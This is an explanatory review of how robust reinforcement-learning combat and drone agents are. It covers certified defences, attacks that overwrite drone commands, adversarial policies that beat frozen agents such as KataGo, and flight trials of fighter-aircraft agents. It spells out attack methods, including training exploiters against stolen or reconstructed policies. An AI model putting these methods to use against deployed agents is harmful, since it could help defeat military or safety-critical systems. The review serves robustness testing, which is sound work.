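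For each action, the method in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) computes a guaranteed minimum for the value the network could predict across all true states within $\varepsilon$ of the observation. It then takes the action with the highest minimum. For example, if the network predicts 0.9 for turning left and 0.6 for turning right, with guaranteed minimums of 0.1 and 0.5, the agent turns right, whereas an ordinary agent would turn left.

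The method also gives an upper limit on how much better the best action for the true state could have been than the chosen one. If turning right has a guaranteed minimum of 0.5, and the highest guaranteed maximum of any action is 0.95, for turning left, then turning right gives up at most 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

Everett and colleagues add this step to an already trained policy, so it needs no examples of attacks. They report that it recovered much of the performance lost to random noise and gradient attacks in tasks such as avoiding pedestrians. The step also allows a different $\varepsilon$ for each input, which suits an aircraft whose radar measures distance and direction with different accuracy.

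The guarantee holds only if the true error stays within $\varepsilon$. For normally distributed errors, Everett and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of readings from one sensor. If an observation had eleven numbers, as in BVR Gym, and their errors were independent, all eleven errors would stay within their limits in only about 60% of steps. A larger $\varepsilon$ would cover more steps but make the agent more cautious.

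The guarantee also holds only if the network's predictions are correct when the observation is accurate. An agent learns these predictions against its training opponents, so they can be wrong against an enemy with new tactics. A certificate against false radar readings therefore gives no protection against an unfamiliar opponent.

### Defences tested on new attacks

Panda and colleagues trained their drone on one kind of corrupted input and tested it on another. They started with an agent that had learned to cope with disturbed actions, then exposed it to a curriculum of gradient perturbations that grew from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25. At each stage, they kept the errors in the agent's reward predictions similar to those of the previous stage so it would not forget what it had learned. Larger steps of 1.0 or 2.0 gave lower rewards.

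Under spoofing with a constant position error, the curriculum agent's drone reached its destination within 500 steps in about 99–100% of flights, compared with about 20–24% for the best of the other robust methods. An agent with no defence did better than those methods but much worse than the curriculum agent. The other methods' robustness to the perturbations in their training did not transfer to spoofing.

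These success rates count every flight that arrived in time, even if the drone collided with something on the way. Under the attack that hides obstacles, most agents eventually reached the destination, but the curriculum agent's median flight was up to about 22% shorter than that of the best robust alternative.

Spoofing was not a fully held-out condition, because Panda and colleagues used tests under spoofing to support their choice of the agent from the stage at 4.0. The position error in those tests was 0.05 units on a course about 13 units long. If the perturbations in training used the same scale, spoofing introduced a new kind of error that was far smaller than those perturbations. Panda and colleagues leave tests with independently trained agents to future work, so the result may depend on a single training run.

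An attacker can also target the environment, rewards, actions or the policy itself instead of the observations (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) deals with attacks on a drone's actions, in which the attacker overwrites a command in the drone's memory after the policy has issued it and before the motors carry it out. The four commands, or channels, are pitch, roll, thrust and gain, which scales the drone's speed.

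ASGARD places a second small network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. The monitor passes normal commands through unchanged and corrects altered ones. In simulated training, a "teacher" version receives full information about each attack and learns to restore the original command. A "student" version then learns to imitate the teacher using only the drone's recent movements and commands.

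To test ASGARD on new attacks, Salehi and Pattabiraman trained it with attacks on one channel, then attacked the other three. They did the same with ARMOR, the earlier drone controller built to withstand sensor errors. The table gives the percentage of missions completed. The first two rows show versions apparently trained with attacks on all four channels.

| Method | Attacks in training | Pitch | Roll | Thrust | Gain |
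|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASGARD | all channels | 95 | 94 | 97 | 94 |
| ARMOR | all channels | 25 | 23 | 68 | 85 |
| ASGARD | pitch | – | 80 | 60 | 91 |
| ARMOR | pitch | – | 18 | 50 | 80 |
| ASGARD | gain | 44 | 81 | 96 | – |
| ARMOR | gain | 16 | 14 | 64 | – |

After training on pitch attacks, ASGARD completed an average of 77% of missions under the three new attacks, compared with 49% for ARMOR. After training on gain attacks, ASGARD averaged 74% and ARMOR 31%. Salehi and Pattabiraman describe this as roughly two to three times ARMOR's success rate, but the ratios are 1.6 and 2.4.

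The first two rows separate the effect of mismatch from that of difficulty. On roll, thrust and gain, ASGARD averages 95% if it has trained on those attacks and 77% if it has trained only on pitch, so unfamiliarity lowers its average by 18 points. ARMOR drops less, from 59% to 49%, so ASGARD is no less affected by unfamiliar channels. ASGARD's advantage comes from handling this type of attack better in general, which is unsurprising because ARMOR cannot correct a command.

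The new attacks also resembled the old ones, because each added a false amount to a command. ASGARD did worse when all four channels were attacked at once, completing 67% of missions, while ARMOR completed none. All of these results come from one simulated quadcopter. Salehi and Pattabiraman also assume that the attacker cannot modify the monitor, which they place in read-only memory. An attacker who could overwrite the monitor's corrected commands on their way to the motors would still bypass the defence.

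## Tests with an opponent trained to beat the agent

An enemy pilot usually can't alter an agent's observations directly, but can change what the agent observes by flying differently. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one frozen policy through ordinary moves in the game. Training one is the most direct way to find out how an agent would do against an enemy who has studied it.

### Training against a frozen agent

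The test has five steps.

1. Freeze the agent, which researchers call the victim.
2. Put the victim inside the simulator, so that the attacker experiences its actions as part of the environment.
3. Train the attacker with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards it for beating the victim.
4. Freeze the attacker and run new fights to measure its win rate.
5. Record how much training the attacker needed and what access it had to the victim.

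The second step turns a game for two players into a problem for one. If we ignore sensor errors, an attacker that picks action $b$ in state $s$ reaches the next state $s'$ with probability

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

These probabilities stay fixed as long as the victim's policy $\pi$ does, so the attacker is learning in an ordinary, stable environment.

A successful attack gives a lower bound on exploitability. No trained attacker $\hat\mu$ can do more harm than the worst possible opponent, so

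$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) \ge v^* - J(\pi; \hat\mu).$$

If the players swap sides between games, the value of the game is a win probability of 0.5. If the attacker then wins 97% of games, the victim wins 3%, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.47. If the attacker wins only 10%, the lower bound is −0.4, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

An attack can fail because the victim is robust, or because the attacker trained too briefly, had a poorly designed reward or got stuck on a mediocre tactic. In Ballard's war game, which used this design, the red team won no battles in more than half of the repetitions but won in others. The settings varied, so some repetitions were harder for red, but a tester who had run only one of the winless repetitions might have wrongly concluded that blue was safe.

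### Simulated wrestling and ball games

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked agents that control simulated robots in four games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. In Kick and Defend, a kicker tries to score against a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, humanoids wrestle each other, and in Sumo Ants, four-legged robots do.

The victims came from earlier research and had trained through self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. Attackers could observe the victim's actions but not the inside of its network. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers against each victim and kept the best.

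In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for a blocker trained through self-play. The attacker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

This tactic is impossible in Sumo Humans, where a robot that falls loses immediately. The attacker instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Two other victims, trained the same way from different random starting points, lost only 62% and 45% of games, less often than they lost to the best normal opponent. These figures also depend on a rule change, because Gleave and colleagues counted a fall without contact as a loss, while the original game counted it as a draw.

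The attacker won 86% of its games in You Shall Not Pass, and the particular way it moved must matter, because unfamiliarity alone cannot explain that result. Gleave and colleagues also tested the victims against an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, even though the random opponent made the activity in the victim's network almost as unusual as the attacker did.

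The controls are less informative in the other games. In Kick and Defend, the random and motionless opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so the kicker often failed even against opponents that weren't trained to exploit it. In Sumo Humans they won less than 1%, but a motionless humanoid presumably collapses and loses at once, whatever the victim does.

In another control, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, typical value in place of the blocker's true position. This masked runner won 99% of games against the attacker, compared with 14% for the normal runner. It did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%. The attacker had therefore won by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Testers can use masking to find out which observations an attack relies on, but hiding the enemy from a combat agent is not a solution.

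The attackers had little success in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are safer when the opponent controls fewer of the values the victims observe (15 joint positions in Sumo Ants and 24 in Sumo Humans). However, the robots also have different bodies, and a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple than a two-legged one.

Retraining the runner against the attacker reduced the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner then lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the original had. They won by lying down and tripping the runner, so retraining had at least forced them to interfere physically.

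### Predicting the victim's next action

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, strengthened the attack by training a second network to imitate the victim. At each step, this network predicts the victim's next action and passes the prediction to the attacker. The imitator needs only recordings of the victim's behaviour and learns at the same time as the attacker.

The table gives the attacker's win rate over 1,000 games. The 2021 method rewards the attacker for lowering the victim's reward as well as raising its own. The last column is calculated from the results of victims retrained against a mix of the imitation-based attacker and the normal opponent.

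| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues' method | 2021 method | Imitation-based | Imitation-based, retrained victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 89% | 8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 67% | 12% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 72% | 9% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The first row shows that a weak attack can miss a victim's weakness. Gleave and colleagues' method won 48% of games in Kick and Defend, which is within the range that random and motionless opponents reached in their own experiment. A tester with only that method might have concluded that the victim had no special weakness, yet the imitation-based attacker beat the same victim in 89% of games. Results for one method can also vary between experiments. Their method won 86% of games in You Shall Not Pass when Gleave and colleagues ran it, but 56% here.

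The low win rates in Sumo Ants may be due more to the rules than to the number of observations. According to Bui and colleagues, the victim can easily force a draw by jumping to the ground before any contact, so attackers learned to draw as well. The imitation-based attacker won 3% of games but lost only 20%.

In the other three games, retraining greatly reduced the victims' losses to the imitation-based attacker and also made them better against the normal opponent. But the victims had trained against that attacker, and Bui and colleagues did not report a new attack on the retrained victims. Gleave and colleagues' results suggest that a new attack might well have succeeded.

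Results for victims retrained against other attackers better show how far the protection extends. In Kick and Defend, a victim retrained against Gleave and colleagues' type of attacker still lost 66% of games to the imitation-based attacker, and a victim retrained against the 2021 type lost 47%. Both figures are well below 89%, but far above the 8% for the victim that had trained against the imitation-based attacker.

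### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The robots in these games are weaker than humans, so they might fail only because they lack skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned through self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

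The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. They started from random networks and trained against increasingly strong versions of KataGo. During their own search, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

The first attacker trained for 20 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

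Wang and colleagues then attacked the corrected program and found a different weakness. The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The attacker won 97% of games against the uncorrected KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human level. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, although a later estimate by some of the same researchers is 10%.

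This attacker beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so it had not become the better Go player. Wang and colleagues use this kind of cycle to distinguish exploiting a weakness from playing well. Combat testers could run the same check by having the attacker fight several other opponents. If it beats all of them, it may just be a stronger pilot than the agent being tested.

As with KataGo, an attack also worked against a replica of the program AlphaZero. Timbers and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

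### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, the developer started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker won fewer games as this training continued, and eventually won none of 50 against a version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games against a defended version with 4,096 visits.

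*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was "iterated" training, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns adapting to each other over nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness. The table gives results against new or further-trained attackers, with the attacker's budget as a percentage of the computation used to train the victim.

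| Victim | Attacker's budget | Victim's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo December 2023, ring positions | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024, more positions | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo May 2024, more positions | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Iterated training | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Iterated training | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

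None of the defences stopped a new attacker. The 91% in the second row came from an unfamiliar trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then prevent it from recapturing. Almost all the other attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's protection against one did not reliably extend to others.

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the iterated victim at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The final round's attacker did much better at high visits but needed 26% of the victim's computation, compared with 10% for the original attack on undefended KataGo. The defence also weakened the iterated victim, which lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo.

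The vision transformer result shows that replacing the type of network did not remove the weakness. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits without any further training. The result does not show that the attack takes little compute, because the attacker trained for 2,632 GPU-days in total, including the original attack it started from, while the victim trained for only 563.

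The nine rounds also show that an attacker can fail against a beatable victim, which a tester might mistake for a good defence. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the victims they had trained to beat, but the final attacker beat all the earlier victims. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the unsuccessful attackers had got stuck.

One proposed measure of robustness is the least computation needed to train an attacker that reaches a given win rate while using no more search than the victim. Testers can only find an upper limit, because an attack that needs less computation may exist. At a 50% win rate, the limit is never more than the computation used to train the victim, since an attacker could train an equal player in the same way. An enemy who steals the victim's network can win half the games without any training.

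### Why average strength is not enough

A weakness that rarely comes up in training has little effect on an agent's average win rate. Suppose an agent always loses from a certain type of position, which occurs in one training fight in 10,000. This lowers its average win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the agent has little incentive to correct the weakness during training. But an opponent that can force that position in every fight will always win.

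Self-play may leave such positions out because both players share the same habits. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the ring weakness, since changing the type of network did not help. Strong players had used KataGo for years after its public release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they trained an attacker to beat it.

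The difference between strong and perfect play is easiest to measure in games that a computer can solve. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares agents against exact solvers in the board games Connect Four and Chomp. It counts play as perfect only if the agent picks an optimal move in every legal position, and notes that an agent can win often without meeting this standard.

A single defeat does not show that an agent is exploitable. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for a version of chess in which players can't see all the enemy's pieces. Obscuro is designed to be hard to exploit, which includes taking some risks at random, so it has a small chance of losing in two moves, even to a beginner. Testers should therefore judge an attacker by its win rate over many fights rather than by its best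 fight.

### Exploiter agents in a training league

Developers can also use trained attackers during training. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, learned in a league that included "exploiter" agents, which were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents rather than to become good all-round players. The main agents then trained against the exploiters and learned to correct those weaknesses. Each exploiter is in effect an adversarial policy, except that its victim keeps learning.

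Wang and colleagues list AlphaStar's league among the methods that may be more robust than self-play but need more computation. Tseng and colleagues' iterated training is a reason for caution, because it also alternated between attack and correction, and the victim remained vulnerable to new attackers. A league contains a wider variety of opponents than their nine rounds did, so it could do better. The final test still needs a new attacker trained after the agent is frozen, because the main agent has already trained against the league's exploiters.

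Finding enough different attacks takes a lot of computation. In the iterated defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the victims. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation. It searches for situations that the agent handles badly, so no attacker has to be trained. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to reduce the human work. In each round, a language model writes four possible reward functions for the attacker and keeps the one that produces the most effective attack. The paper reports stronger attacks than earlier methods across six environments, including humanoid sumo.

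### Air combat, drone swarms and war games

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trained an opponent to beat a frozen air-combat, drone-swarm or war-game agent, but one may exist. Older work provides a partial example in which the learned agent was the adversary and its opponent was fixed. Han and colleagues trained an F-16 agent against a fixed decision tree, and the agent, with its "Dive and Chase" tactic, was an adversarial policy against that tree. The tree was much simpler than a neural network, but the example shows that ordinary flying can expose a fixed habit in air combat too.

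Tests in which an attacker takes over one drone in a swarm need an additional control. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that making a single member of a team act at random can severely increase the team's failure rate. It criticises an earlier attack for not separating the harm done by a hostile member from the harm of losing a useful one. A tester could compare the swarm's performance when one drone is hostile, when it acts at random and when it is switched off.

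Whether the Go results carry over to war depends largely on the attacker's access to the agent. Gleave and colleagues' attackers played against their victims for 20 million steps. At 96 decisions per fight, as in BVR Gym, that would be about 208,000 full-length duels, or more than six years of flying. An enemy could run that many only in a simulator, with a captured or stolen copy of the agent. The attacks on defended versions of KataGo took between about 1,400 and 7,300 GPU-days, or two to ten weeks on 100 GPUs, and a state could supply that much computing.

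An enemy without a copy of the agent might build an imitation by observing its behaviour. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) suggests that an attacker could reconstruct a drone's navigation policy from the unencrypted position and velocity signals that aircraft broadcast. The paper uses this idea to justify attacks on the drone's inputs, but an attacker could also train an opponent against the reconstructed policy. Military aircraft can stop broadcasting, and an enemy may see only a few of their fights, so the imitation would probably be much less accurate than a stolen copy.

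Attacks can also transfer from one agent to another. Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People can learn the tactic too. A member of Wang's team, an expert Go player, studied it in game records and then won more than 90% of games online against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer assistance. An enemy could likewise discover a tactic by attacking a similar agent and then teach it to pilots, who would not need access to the agent they face.

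The attacker's task is harder in combat than in Go because the rules of Go are known exactly, while an enemy's simulator may model the radar, missiles or flight incorrectly, so a tactic that works in simulation may fail in the air. The defender can also replace the policy. KataGo's update made the original attacker almost useless until Wang and colleagues trained it further. Regular updates could therefore make attacks harder, provided the enemy can't quickly obtain each new version. But each new policy would need its own attack test, because an update that removes one weakness may leave or create others.

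## Human opponents and flight tests

A human pilot can notice an agent's habits and change tactics within minutes, and a real aircraft has sensors and flight behaviour that no simulator reproduces exactly. Trials with pilots and aircraft can therefore reveal weaknesses that simulated tests miss. These trials are expensive, so they are rare. The companies and agencies that run them usually publish much less detail than simulation researchers do.

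### The AlphaDogfight final

On 20 August 2020, an agent called Falco beat an F-16 instructor 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Heron Systems, a small US company, had built it for DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, where Pope and colleagues' agent finished second. According to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the event, eight teams competed over three days to face the pilot, who appeared only under his call sign, "Banger".

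Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that Falco had perfect information about both aircraft. Each aircraft damaged the enemy by keeping it inside an imaginary cone, 3,000 ft (914 m) long and 1° wide, instead of firing a gun. If 1° is the full angle, the cone is only 16 m wide at its far end, and a sideways error of 8 m in the enemy's measured position there would be enough to spoil the aim.

Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, said that in earlier fights Falco and Lockheed Martin's agent often damaged each other head-on, and that Falco won many of these fights by staying on target fractions of a second longer. An ordinary radar error could remove such an advantage, so the 5–0 result is not evidence that Falco would win with realistic sensors.

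Conditions had changed more for Banger than for Falco. He flew with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset, and felt none of the forces of a hard turn. In real training flights, safety rules keep aircraft at least 500 ft apart and limit the angles from which pilots may shoot. The simulation did not enforce these rules, and both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger thought Falco exploited the caution the rules had taught him. Falco presumably kept the sensor and aircraft models from its training, so for the agent this was a swap test in which only the opponent was new.

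Unlike Falco, Banger could learn during the event. In the fifth fight, he took the combat down to the minimum altitude, below which an aircraft counts as crashed. Heron's agents had broken this limit in almost half of defensive situations in earlier trials, and the company had focused on fixing this before the final event. Falco stayed above the limit and won the fight.

Five wins in a row are good evidence that Falco was the better fighter under these conditions, although an agent that wins only 55% of its fights would win five in a row 5% of the time. They are weaker evidence of how Falco would do against other pilots, who may have different habits. Only one fight tested the low-altitude tactic, and if Falco still failed in half of such situations, it would have had an even chance of surviving that fight.

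Banger also had little time to find a weakness in Falco. The five fights took about ten minutes, during which Falco made some 6,000 decisions at ten per second, whereas Gleave and colleagues' attackers practised against their victims for 20 million steps. Falco would have faced a harder test against a pilot who had practised against a copy of it or studied records of hundreds of its fights, as the Go expert studied KataGo's defeats.

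Bell attributed Falco's robustness to its training league of 102 agents, which differed in their rewards, controls and network designs. This is plausible, but the result cannot confirm it because Banger did not fight a version of Falco trained without the league.

### Learned agents in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has modified a two-seat F-16, the X-62A, so that experimental software can fly it. Learned agents flew it in dogfights in 2023 (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that the X-62A later intercepted another jet using a real infrared sensor. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying an F-16 converted under the VENOM programme.

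TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Saab's Gripen E fighter flew in Sweden with Centaur, an agent from the company Helsing. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reports that Saab has since flown its own agents on the Gripen E.

The table lists the details given in these accounts. An asterisk marks flights whose details come only from the makers of the agent or aircraft.

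| Flights | Real inputs about the enemy | Enemy | What varied | Failures published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | not stated | crewed F-16s | defensive, then head-on fights | no wins or losses given |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025* | onboard sensors and an early-warning aircraft | crewed Gripen D | distance, speed, direction, command data on or off | no |
| VENOM F-16, 2026 | not stated | none mentioned | not stated | no |
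| X-62A intercepts, 2026* | infrared sensor | T-38 jet | not stated | no |
| Gripen E with Saab's agents, 2026* | not stated | not stated | not stated | no |

The Air Force and DARPA took part in the programmes behind the other two accounts, so none of the five is independent.

In the 2023 dogfights, the X-62A and its opponents came as close as 2,000 ft at 1,200 miles per hour. If this was their closing speed, they were just over a second from collision. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off but never had to during the dogfights. This is evidence that the agents flew safely, but without a record of wins and losses, nobody outside the programme can judge how well they fought. The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, so early and late flights may not have tested the same policy.

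In the 2026 intercepts, an infrared sensor pod tracked a T-38 and passed its data to the agent, which flew the X-62A into position. Lockheed Martin describes this as a move from simulated target data to real sensor data. The company reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated. It also does not say whether the T-38 tried to escape or how clearly it stood out against the sky.

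The Centaur flights came closest to testing the effect of swapping the sensor model. In some runs, the testers cut off data from the command system to test robustness, according to Saab (2025). The published accounts do not compare results with and without this data, so the size of any loss in performance is unknown. *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter* (Taylor, 2025) cites Helsing's statement that Centaur learned through self-play, but the accounts do not show how much its training opponents resembled the Gripen D's pilot.

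Centaur's weapons were also simulated, even though it flew in a real aircraft. The range and accuracy of its missiles came from a model, so the flights could not reveal errors in that model.

Centaur may have sometimes lost. Ground News' *Saab, Helsing Let Gripen Fighter Fly with AI in Charge* (2025) quotes Marcus Wandt, Saab's head of innovation, as saying that the winner varied. However, Ground News only collects other outlets' articles, and the quotation gives no numbers.

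Saab's own agents trained for millions of simulated flight hours before they flew the Gripen E in beyond-visual-range (BVR) scenarios. AIN reported the work in *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (3 November 2026). Saab says it has validated the BVR capability in real flight, but Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* notes that Saab still plans to test the agents in a wider range of flight scenarios. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects operational testing or use within months.

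Saab may have tested its agents more widely in simulation. NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, a Russian summary of an interview with the magazine FlightGlobal, reports that the company checks each agent under difficult conditions, including interference, before installing it on an aircraft. These tests could include jamming, which BVR Sim does not yet fully model, but the summary gives no results.

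The VENOM flights mainly demonstrate a way to test agents, rather than evaluate a particular one. Engineers fitted a standard F-16 with a kit that lets an agent operate the flight controls and sensors, and a pilot on board can take back control with a switch. DARPA plans to use several of these aircraft in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), on beyond-visual-range combat between groups of aircraft.

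AIR is supposed to address problems that earlier researchers avoided. DARPA's *AIR* lists these as fully integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and deception. James Valpiani, the programme's manager at the time of the VENOM announcement, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat agents would perform in war. AIR will develop its agents on crewed F-16s and then transfer them to an uncrewed aircraft. The transfer will change the aircraft model again, and Sun and Tan's results suggest that the controller between policy and aircraft will need separate checks.

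### A drone interceptor in flight

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* gives a much fuller account of its flights, including the failures. The interceptor is a model aircraft with a 1.7 m wingspan that chases drones. Onboard software draws a box around the target in the camera image, and a Kalman filter uses the box to estimate the target's position and speed. The policy uses this estimate and the aircraft's own motion to set the throttle and control surfaces. During training, the simulator distorted and delayed the box, removed it for long stretches, and varied the aircraft's physical properties by up to 30%.

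The first flights were difficult, and the researchers could not tell whether the policy or the camera had caused a failed attempt. They used virtual targets to separate the two causes.

1. A program holds the coordinates of an imaginary target.
2. It uses the interceptor's measured position and orientation to calculate where a target 1.7 m wide would appear in the camera image.
3. It sends the calculated box to the Kalman filter in place of the camera's.
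4. The policy flies the real aircraft towards the imaginary target.

The camera cannot be the reason the policy misses a virtual target. If the policy hits virtual targets but misses similar real ones, the problem is probably caused by the camera or the detection software.

One problem was that telemetry, the stream of measurements from the aircraft, reached the policy only 10 to 20 times per second in early flights, compared with 40 to 50 times per second in training. At 10 readings per second, an aircraft rolling at 90° per second turns 9° between readings, compared with about 2° at 50 readings per second. A policy that treats the latest reading as current may therefore correct its roll too late.

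The varied training did not prevent this problem because it did not include such slow telemetry. The researchers fixed it by matching the rate used in training, which they call a key insight. They do not report success rates at the slower rate, so the size of the effect is unknown. A low rate is not necessarily harmful. Falco controlled its aircraft only about ten times per second, as Heron had designed and trained it to do.

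Another mismatch came from an input that gave earlier policies the time since the start of the engagement. In training, this time never exceeded the length of one simulated episode. In flight, the controller ran continuously while an operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the input soon exceeded any value from training, and the policy behaved unpredictably. The researchers removed the input.

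The table shows the results of the later flights.

| Target | Attempts | Interceptions | Other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | 1 turned away |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 | 2 near misses, 2 aborted |
| Real, evading | 6 | 3 | 1 chased the wrong object, 2 unexplained |

The tests with virtual targets showed that the camera did not cause all the faults. In the two aborted attempts, the interceptor steered away from the target, probably because the Kalman filter estimated an unreasonable distance even though it received calculated boxes without gaps. The filter may also have caused the failure against the stationary target, but the researchers did not record its estimates on that flight.

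The policy intercepted half of the moving virtual targets and half of the real ones, but these figures are not comparable. A moving virtual target counted as intercepted if the interceptor passed within 3 m of it. With the real target, the pilots took over to prevent a collision, and the interceptor's distances in the three successes, estimated from video, were 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 m. It probably came closer than estimated in the last two, but possibly none of the three would meet the 3 m standard.

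The real target dodged and flew at roughly 15 m/s, while the virtual one followed a fixed loop at 8 m/s, so this step changed the opponent as well as the camera input. The researchers could have separated the effects of these changes by giving a virtual target the same speed and evasive moves as the real one. They also did not fly a conventional controller against either target, so there is no reference for how difficult the interceptions were.

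In one failed attempt, the interceptor chased a bird or another aircraft that the operators had also mistaken for the target. It kept flying towards the filter's estimate even when the camera had detected nothing for 3.7 seconds. Training with long gaps in detection had probably taught the policy to keep pursuing, which helped in another attempt when the camera lost the real target for 1.7 seconds. But the simulator had never produced false detections, so the policy could not learn when to stop pursuing.

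After the flights, the researchers discovered that an error in the training simulator had made turning about twice as hard as in reality. They regard the policy's success despite this error as a sign of robustness. However, the policy might have performed worse if the simulator had made turning too easy instead.

### Transfer, safe flight and new enemies

Flight tests can support three findings about a policy, none of which implies the others. The policy transfers if it still works when a real aircraft and real sensors replace the simulated $P$ and $O$. It flies safely if the aircraft stays within limits such as a minimum altitude. It is robust to a new opponent if it still wins when $\mu$ changes.

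The interceptor's policy transferred to a real aircraft, but it performs poorly against some new targets. In training, targets flew at no more than 12 m/s along each axis. In simulated tests against targets flying at 20 m/s, the policy intercepted 70.2%, while pure pursuit, a conventional method that keeps the aircraft's nose pointed at the target, intercepted 91.8%. If a policy trained on fast targets would do at least as well as pure pursuit, the mismatch between training and test speeds lowered the interception rate by at least 21.6 percentage points.

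The policy's success also depended on its direction of approach. In simulation, it intercepted 83.3% of targets when it started behind them, as it mostly had in training, but only 47.2% when it approached at 45°. Successful flights behind slow targets could not have revealed either weakness.

Falco beat a new opponent, but its routine close passes would have been unsafe in a real training flight. In the X-62A dogfights, the aircraft stayed at least 2,000 ft apart, so an agent that relied on passing within 500 ft of its opponent could not have used that tactic. The opposing pilot may also have to avoid dangerous tactics. Flight tests with crewed aircraft can therefore miss an agent's strengths and weaknesses in close combat.

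Developers can also make flight safer without improving the policy. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on the X-62A of a safety filter that can supervise either a pilot or an agent. The filter continually predicts whether a preset recovery manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. When the margin is large, the filter passes commands through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, it blends in more of the recovery manoeuvre, which can eventually take over completely.

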